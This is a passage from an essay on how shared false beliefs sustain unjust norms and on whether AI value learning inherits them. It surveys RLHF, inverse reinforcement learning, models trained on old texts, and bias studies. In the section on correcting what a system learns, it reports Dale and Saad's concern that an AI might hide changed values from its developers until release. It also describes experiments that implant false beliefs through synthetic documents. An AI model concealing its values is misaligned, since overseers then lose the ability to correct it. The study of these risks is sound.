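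Most of the men in Riyadh already thought that women should be allowed to work, so they did not have to change their minds about that. The mistaken belief about their neighbours had kept some of them from acting on their view. Many of the Americans apparently had other reasons for their views on immigration, so they could accept the new figure without changing those views. The Saudi men also learned about people like themselves who were sitting in the same room, whereas the Americans had to trust a statistic from a stranger.

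This limits what we can learn from the Saudi result about beliefs that people actually share. If 87% of the men had opposed women's work, telling them so would probably have discouraged the few who supported it. Publishing people's true opinions helps when most of them privately doubt the norm. In a village where nearly everyone sincerely believes in witches, an accurate survey would only reassure the magistrate that others share his belief.

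### What makes a false premise correctable

People can test a belief only once somebody has stated it. Doctors had stated their belief about newborns, but the juror who distrusted an "unchaste" witness had not stated the belief behind that distrust. Slaveholders wrote at length about how contented their slaves were, which gave their opponents a claim to test.

Evidence must then reach the people who hold the belief. Southern slaveholders understood this. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist papers that had arrived by post, and from 1836 to 1844 House of Representatives rules prevented discussion of antislavery petitions. Evidence that does arrive can still have no effect because people distrust its source. Derek Black, who grew up in the white nationalist movement, describes in Time how friendships with Jewish students and students of colour at college led Black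 to seriously consider the evidence against racist claims about intelligence and crime. Black already believed in following the evidence before college, but could listen to it properly only after coming to care about the people it concerned. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the difference between the Riyadh and immigration experiments.

The people who suffer from a mistake often have the best evidence of it. Courts in the slave states generally did not let black people testify against white people, so a judge could hear many cases about slavery without hearing a slave accuse an owner. Newborns cannot testify, so researchers had to measure their hormones. This matters for Anderson's view because babies and animals cannot organise a boycott, so any improvement in their treatment has to come from other people. Those people can collect evidence on their behalf if they think to look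 for it.

Finally, people must be able to disagree without ruining their lives. Any of Brisbane's neighbours who shared his doubts could see what had happened to him and had good reason to keep quiet. Each would then have gone on thinking everyone else was sure. The researchers in Saudi Arabia avoided this problem by asking the men privately and reporting only the total.

These conditions make correction possible but do not guarantee it. Americans can freely read and criticise accurate immigration statistics, yet many still get the numbers wrong. The conditions also depend on each other. A free press would not have helped an enslaved woman if no editor believed her, and a court that admitted her evidence would have helped her little if the jurors feared their neighbours.

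### Can people discover a duty to keep their beliefs open to correction?

Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that practical ethics should take seriously how false factual beliefs subvert people's morality. He wants individuals and institutions to have "meta-virtues" that guard against the most common and predictable errors. A meta-virtue might be a habit of asking who taught us that our enemies are dangerous, or a hospital's practice of having outsiders review its deaths. People can understand why such safeguards are useful without knowing which of their beliefs are false.

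This makes Kant's test useful. Suppose a magistrate's maxim is to punish anyone who denies that witches exist, to keep the village safe. In Rawls's version of the test, he has to imagine a world where every magistrate does this, without knowing what place he would have in it. He might be a woman whose neighbours have wrongly accused her, with nobody willing to speak for her. To see the danger, he only has to know that courts and learned men sometimes make mistakes, which he presumably knows already from cases of theft. So he could reject the maxim while still wrongly believing in witches.

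Kant similarly argued in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) that one generation may not bind the next to a fixed doctrine and so prevent it from correcting errors and extending its knowledge. He called this a crime against human nature. He also thought that people must be free to use their reason in public, as scholars addressing readers, even if they have to obey orders in their jobs. Readers such as Forster later used this freedom to criticise Kant's own claims about race.

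However, a false belief can also affect how people apply this maxim. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century handbook for witch-hunters, begins by arguing that it is heresy to deny that witches exist. A magistrate who accepts this will regard a sceptic as a threat to the village, perhaps as an ally of the witches, and silencing him will look like self-defence. The Nazis likewise treated critics as enemies of the people. A community is therefore most likely to recognise the duty while disagreement still seems harmless, and it does better to write the duty into law then than to rely on frightened officials to work it out later.

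The test also leaves open whose objections people have to hear. A slaveholder could sincerely support free debate among white men, and many were proud of their debating. To include the people he enslaved, he would have had to recognise that they had something to tell him, and he had grown up among people who denied it. But his own reasons for allowing debate should have led him to listen to them too, because if he wanted to know whether slaves were content, he was refusing to ask the only people who knew.

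No one can maintain a free press or an honest school system alone, but most people influence what somebody else believes. In *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs*, Buchanan (2025) argues that people and organisations can be to blame for creating an environment in which others are likely to acquire racist or otherwise dangerous beliefs, and that this can reduce or even cancel the blame of those they influence. On this view, the planter shares the blame for his daughter's failure to buy the blankets. She may be less to blame than he is, unless an enslaved woman told her that the children were cold and she did not go to look.

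## Can AI systems learn human values without learning the mistaken beliefs behind them?

Companies that build AI systems also influence what other people believe, and they train these systems largely on what people have written and chosen. A language model, a program that generates text, learns from an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then usually refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. RLHF is one form of value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or writings so that an AI system can act on it.

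If the planter's daughter had rated answers about how to run a plantation, she would have preferred those that left out blankets for the slaves, because she thought slaves did not feel the cold. A system trained on her ratings could learn that slaves do not feel the cold, or that it does not matter if they do. She would not have wanted it to learn either if she had known the truth.

### Two explanations of one choice

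A hospital might want an AI system to learn from its clinicians how to treat pain. One clinician gives patients from a particular group less pain relief than she gives other patients with the same injury. She may care less about their pain, or she may falsely believe that they feel less pain, as some of the medical trainees in Hoffman and colleagues' study did.

Suppose a clinician sets a painkiller dose by multiplying the weight she gives a patient's pain by how much pain she thinks the patient is in. The patient's pain is really 8 out of 10. If she gives it full weight but thinks it is only 4, the dose is 1 × 4 = 4. If she knows it is 8 but gives it half weight, the dose is 0.5 × 8 = 4. An AI system that learns only from the dose can't distinguish underestimating the pain from giving it less weight.

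Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only when one predicts it better than the other. Here both predict the same doses, so a system that starts by treating them as equally likely will still do so after seeing her prescriptions, even for a thousand more patients.

Now suppose the hospital shows her good evidence that these patients feel as much pain as anyone else, and she begins to treat the groups equally. Let the chance of this be 0.9 if a false belief was the cause. If she cares less, let it be 0.2, since she might change anyway to avoid trouble. The probability that she had acted on a false belief is then

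0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

If she ignores the evidence and carries on as before, it falls to about 11%. These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Probability of a false belief beforehand | Chance that an uncaring clinician would change | Afterwards, if she changes | Afterwards, if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.7, because managers are checking | 56% | 25% |
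| 20% | 0.2 | 53% | 3% |

The system learns from the correction because the correction changes only her belief. But somebody at the hospital has to know that the belief is false. If everyone there shares it, including the people who build the system, nobody will correct her and the odds will stay even.

### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning programs infer what people want from what they do. They often assume that people choose what best serves their own goals, apart from random mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) replaced that assumption with a model of people who can have false beliefs and give in to temptation.

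In one example from Evans and colleagues, a man takes a long route through a small town and eats at the Vegetarian Cafe. On the way he passes a noodle shop, which is closed. A program that assumed he knew the shop was closed could not explain the detour by a wish for noodles. Evans and colleagues' program compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses, and favours those that best predict his walk. He may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or he may have wanted the cafe all along and taken the long route to avoid walking past a doughnut shop.

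The researchers also asked 40 people to explain the walk in their own words. The three kinds of explanation they gave most often were also the three that the program scored highest. In another test, the program's data showed someone choosing doughnuts on two occasions and the cafe on one. The program calculated a 59% probability that he really preferred the cafe, because the pattern suggested temptation. Of 50 people asked to judge the same choices, 54% thought he preferred the cafe.

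So a program can allow for a false belief when it infers what someone wants. But the researchers had supplied the fact that the noodle shop was closed, and they checked the program's conclusions against the judgement of people who knew this. If those people had also thought the shop was open, they would have had to explain the walk in some other way. Similarly, colleagues of the surgeon who operated on newborns with little anaesthetic would have attributed his choice to prudence. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

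### What behaviour cannot show

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a more general difficulty. It describes a person using a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how she turns those wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is π = *p*(*R*). An observer sees π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

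For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. Three strange accounts therefore fit the clinician perfectly:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is completely rational.
- She wants nothing at all, and her prescriptions are mere habit.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own lights.

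When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here, because these strange accounts are among the simplest available. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account also gives another account that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. Their argument assumes a reasonable measure of simplicity, but it does not depend on how much behaviour the observer has seen.

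In the hospital example, we learned a good deal from watching the clinician after the correction only because we had assumed that people mostly act on what they care about and believe. The figures 0.9 and 0.2 came from that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to act, and we cannot learn them from observation alone. People understand each other as well as they do because they share many of these assumptions.

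However, a society's false beliefs can affect these assumptions too. Samuel Cartwright blamed a disease for slaves' running away. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, he treated evidence of what they wanted as evidence of a defective planner. A system that learned from him how to recognise irrational behaviour would have inferred that slaves preferred to stay, even after observing thousands of escapes.

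Later work has defined the problem more precisely and, in some cases, made it easier. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a very mild error in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever avoid such errors, though some common models tolerate more of them than others.

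Rawat and Rust (2026) compare this research with similar work in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If researchers know what people want, they can sometimes infer what they believe. For example, professional tennis players want to win the game, so where they serve reveals what they think will work. Researchers can also learn more about what rational people want by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. But to infer wants from choices, economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption is sensible for commuters who drive the same road every day, but it is wrong for a society with a shared false belief, where it would lead researchers to interpret people's mistakes as preferences.

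People who start out mistaken may also learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove that some methods can recover a learner's preferences and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. They assume that the learner's choices improve with experience. The planter's daughter's choices would not have improved, because running the plantation gave her no feedback about who was cold at night.

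### When the people giving feedback are mistaken

Most developers ask people to judge an AI system's behaviour rather than inferring values from how people live, and these judges can have false beliefs about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the evaluators gave it a good rating and reinforced the wrong behaviour.

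Lang and Forré propose working out what evaluators believed they saw and treating their ratings as judgments of that. In their model, an evaluator's rating is a sum over the features of a situation. Each feature adds the value she places on it multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present.

In the newborn case, suppose an evaluator values a baby's survival at +10 and severe pain at −8. A baby survives an operation in agony, so by her own values the result is worth 2. But she thinks the baby felt nothing, so she rates it 10. A system that assumes she saw the situation correctly will infer that she values the pain at 0. If the system instead accounts for what she believed, it will infer only that she values survival at 10. This is an improvement because the system then treats her value for pain as unknown and still to be learned.

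If the system treats pain as one feature wherever it occurs, it could find out how she values newborns' pain by asking her about an adult in agony. If it treats adults' pain and newborns' pain as separate features, it can't learn anything about newborns from her answer about adults, and she can never reveal how she values newborns' pain because she never believes there is any. Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears if evaluators' beliefs about the cases they see cover all the combinations of features that can occur. So the system needs a suitable description of the situation before it can learn from people's judgements, just as people need one before they can test a maxim.

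The method also needs an account of what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to help build one, since nobody could write it all down. This could work for a ball that one evaluator misjudged. But a model that had learned from the same textbooks as the evaluator might not identify her belief about newborns as a mistake.

Raters may sometimes have no preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often answer complex moral questions without a stable view, and that developers should check for this before combining their answers. For example, a rater who has never thought about whether newborns feel pain still has to choose one of the answers she is shown.

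### Proposals for correcting what a system learns

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more", thought faster and had grown up further together, where those wishes agreed. This is a form of idealisation, which replaces people's actual judgements with those they would make if better informed or more reflective. It gives the right result for the clinician if a false belief was her only reason for treating people unequally, because with true beliefs she would treat everyone equally.

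But to predict what she would want, the system has to know which of her attitudes depend on the belief, and her behaviour did not show that. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a related worry about reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two agree. They call all such proposals underdefined and disputed.

Developers could ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026) consider this in *Position*, which argues against aligning AI with people's combined preferences. They think it would be better than collecting ordinary ratings, but that people's existing beliefs would still distort their answers. Many people would also give the respectable answer, whatever their real reason.

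In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that because people disagree about values, we should look for principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. One way to do this is for people to imagine that they do not know their own place in society. This would stop clinicians from choosing a rule that favoured their own group. But like Rawls's version of Kant's test, it would not remove false beliefs that everyone shares, such as the belief that newborns feel no pain.

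Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate. A medical assistant would then follow the standards of good medical care instead of copying one clinician's habits, which helps when the standards are better than the habits. Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values would also take part in the negotiation, and that the procedure could endorse those values. The surgeon's case suggests a further difficulty, because many of his colleagues did as he did, and a system that learned its role from them would have classed their practice as good medicine.

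Dale and Saad (2024) would look at where values come from. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, they adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, the same reasoning applies to some of our values, on the grounds that natural selection would have given us those values whether or not they were correct.

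Such arguments could give developers a reason to leave out a value, give it less weight, or ignore the preferences of people whose views rest on discredited beliefs about outsiders. They would naturally apply to slavery's defenders, since profit would have led planters to think that slaves did not feel the cold whether or not this was true. But kindness to one's own children presumably evolved too, and nobody proposes leaving it out. If an argument discredited every value, developers would have no values left to align an AI system with.

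Dale and Saad also see dangers in teaching AI systems to revise their values when they encounter these arguments. A system trained to accept all of them may give up values it ought to keep. If it never encounters them in training, it may do so afterwards and change unexpectedly. And a system that expected its developers to object might hide its new values until they released it. Dale and Saad compare this to a child in a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she can leave.

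A different proposal is for AI systems to learn from the history of moral change. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues built *ProgressGym* (2024) from nine centuries of historical text and a set of language models trained on successive periods. Researchers can use it to test whether a program can follow changes in human values or predict the next ones. A program that did this well could avoid treating the morality of its own time as final, but it would need a way to distinguish improvements from other changes. For example, a program that extrapolated German attitudes to Jews from 1920 to 1938 might have predicted the attitudes of 1940 quite accurately without identifying them as a moral decline.

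Kazeev and Phan prefer a minimum standard that people's preferences cannot override. They want AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and they want accuracy to be tested against outside evidence, such as how well a system forecasts events, rather than raters' approval. This seems the most practical of the proposals for the clinician, because the system would learn how much pain patients feel from medical research and would rely on people only to learn how much pain matters.

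It works less well for beliefs that nobody has stated, such as the one behind the juror's distrust of "unchaste" women. Lawfulness can also have the opposite effect, as it would have had under the slave states' laws against teaching enslaved people to read. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and do not think AI systems must carry out every lawful request.

### Models that have read only old books

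Researchers have recently begun to train language models only on text from before a certain date. These models come close to a natural experiment because they show what a system learns from a society's writing without access to later discoveries.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested Talkie, a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text published before 1930. They had it complete 12 sentences about contested moral questions, such as contraception and married women's work, and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the sentences.

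Some of Talkie's reasons were empirical claims that can be checked. It judged marriage between people of different races unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and it called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable because this stops him from doing worse. But the researchers had Talkie give a one-word verdict first and then a reason, so the reason need not have produced the verdict. It could be a justification added afterward, like what the father on the plantation told himself about the blankets.

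People who talked to Talkie afterwards often pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but its judgements about particular groups did not. Kant's writings in the 1780s have the same inconsistency, and a model trained on a society's books would probably reproduce it.

The ten disagreements make the change in moral opinion look larger than it is, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions. The two models differ in size, style and training as well as date. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side until the researchers forced it to. They could compare Talkie's answers to eight of the questions with polls taken from the 1930s onwards, and five matched majority opinion.

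Other models trained on old texts show how factual a prejudice can sound. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced a stock hostile figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic report and invented the statistics, giving a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, a total of 82,000 for the whole province. A reader could recognise the prejudice more easily in the tavern-keeper than in the statistics. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice, so the subject of the prompt mattered. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

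These models are imperfect evidence of what people in the past believed. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model of old texts may not capture how their writers thought, and that the surviving record is a biased sample. For example, few enslaved people could publish, so a model trained on Southern books from 1850 would reflect what slaveholders thought of enslaved people much better than what enslaved people thought of slaveholders.

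Later knowledge can also leak in. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note that Talkie could name the American president of 1936. They trained their own model on text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it conversation, they used answers built almost entirely from words in old documents, because modern answers would have introduced modern attitudes. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much of any conversational model's morality comes from the books and how much from the people who refined it.

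### Does a model that knows the facts still repeat the norm?

Modern models are trained on text that refutes false beliefs as well as text that repeats them. If bad norms always followed from false beliefs, a model that had learned the facts would not repeat the norms.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine medical questions, including whether black people have thicker skin. All four sometimes gave answers based on racial myths. Those models are now long out of date, and developers can correct such myths fairly easily once somebody has published a list of them.

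Later studies looked at decisions instead. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, although income is not a medical reason for a scan. The models could have learned this pattern from records of hospitals where richer patients got more scans, without learning any false belief about rich people's bodies. But the problem does not appear everywhere that people might expect it. In another 2025 study, Cameron Young and colleagues found no racial difference in two models' recommendations of opioids for pain.

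A model's decisions can conflict with its statements. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that models which described African Americans favourably when asked directly still assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Human feedback had improved what the models said about African Americans without removing the association between the dialect and less prestigious work.

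Researchers have also put false beliefs into models on purpose. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated many documents that treated a false claim as true and trained a model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models hold such beliefs. The models often used the false claim when reasoning about related questions and kept to it when challenged, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were less stable. So a model can learn a belief, and reason from it, by training on documents that merely take it for granted, much as people learn one from a word like "unchaste".

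These experiments changed models' factual beliefs, but they do not show what happens to a norm when the belief behind it is corrected. Researchers could test this by repeating the hospital example with a model. They would implant the belief that one group feels less pain, let the model learn to prescribe less for that group, and then correct only the belief. If the model then prescribed equally across groups, it had been reasoning from the belief. If it still prescribed less for that group, it had learned the practice separately, and telling it the facts would be no more effective than telling the father.

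### Beliefs that come back to the people who taught them

Once people rely on AI systems for advice, the systems' mistakes can also change what people believe. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. A program trained on their answers classified the faces as sad 65% of the time, and new participants who saw the program's answers became more likely to say "sad".

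Qiu and colleagues suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that the same process could entrench a society's beliefs and values. They found that the variety of ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT dropped after the release of some new versions. The drops might have other causes, such as a change in who was using ChatGPT or what they were using it for. But the mechanism is plausible. Advisers who had all consulted the same model would be no more independent of one another than the teachers and ministers of Buchanan's childhood.

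### What developers tell their models about existing morality

Developers have to decide how far a model should trust the moral views it has learned. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. The document allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics. When it acts, however, Claude should keep "a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways" and respect norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and exploitation. Claude should suspect its reasoning if it leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these norms. Anthropic also hopes that if Claude comes to see a moral question more clearly than people do, it will try to persuade them by legitimate argument.

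A default towards conventional conduct is good protection against a clever argument for something terrible. Kretschmer would have done better to distrust any argument for shooting children. But witch-hunters and slaveholders also professed most of the norms that Anthropic lists, and the magistrate thought he was enforcing the norm against murder. The default would not have shown him that the woman was innocent, and where the convention itself was mistaken, as with operating on newborns, it would have favoured continuing the practice.

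Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, models should present the relevant arguments on moral questions, give more weight to views with stronger factual or scholarly support, and state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. A model that followed this advice today would give no weight to the belief that black people feel less pain. In 1851 it would have found scholarly support for that belief in Cartwright's articles, and the instruction on human rights would have protected against his views only if the model counted enslaved people among those who had rights.
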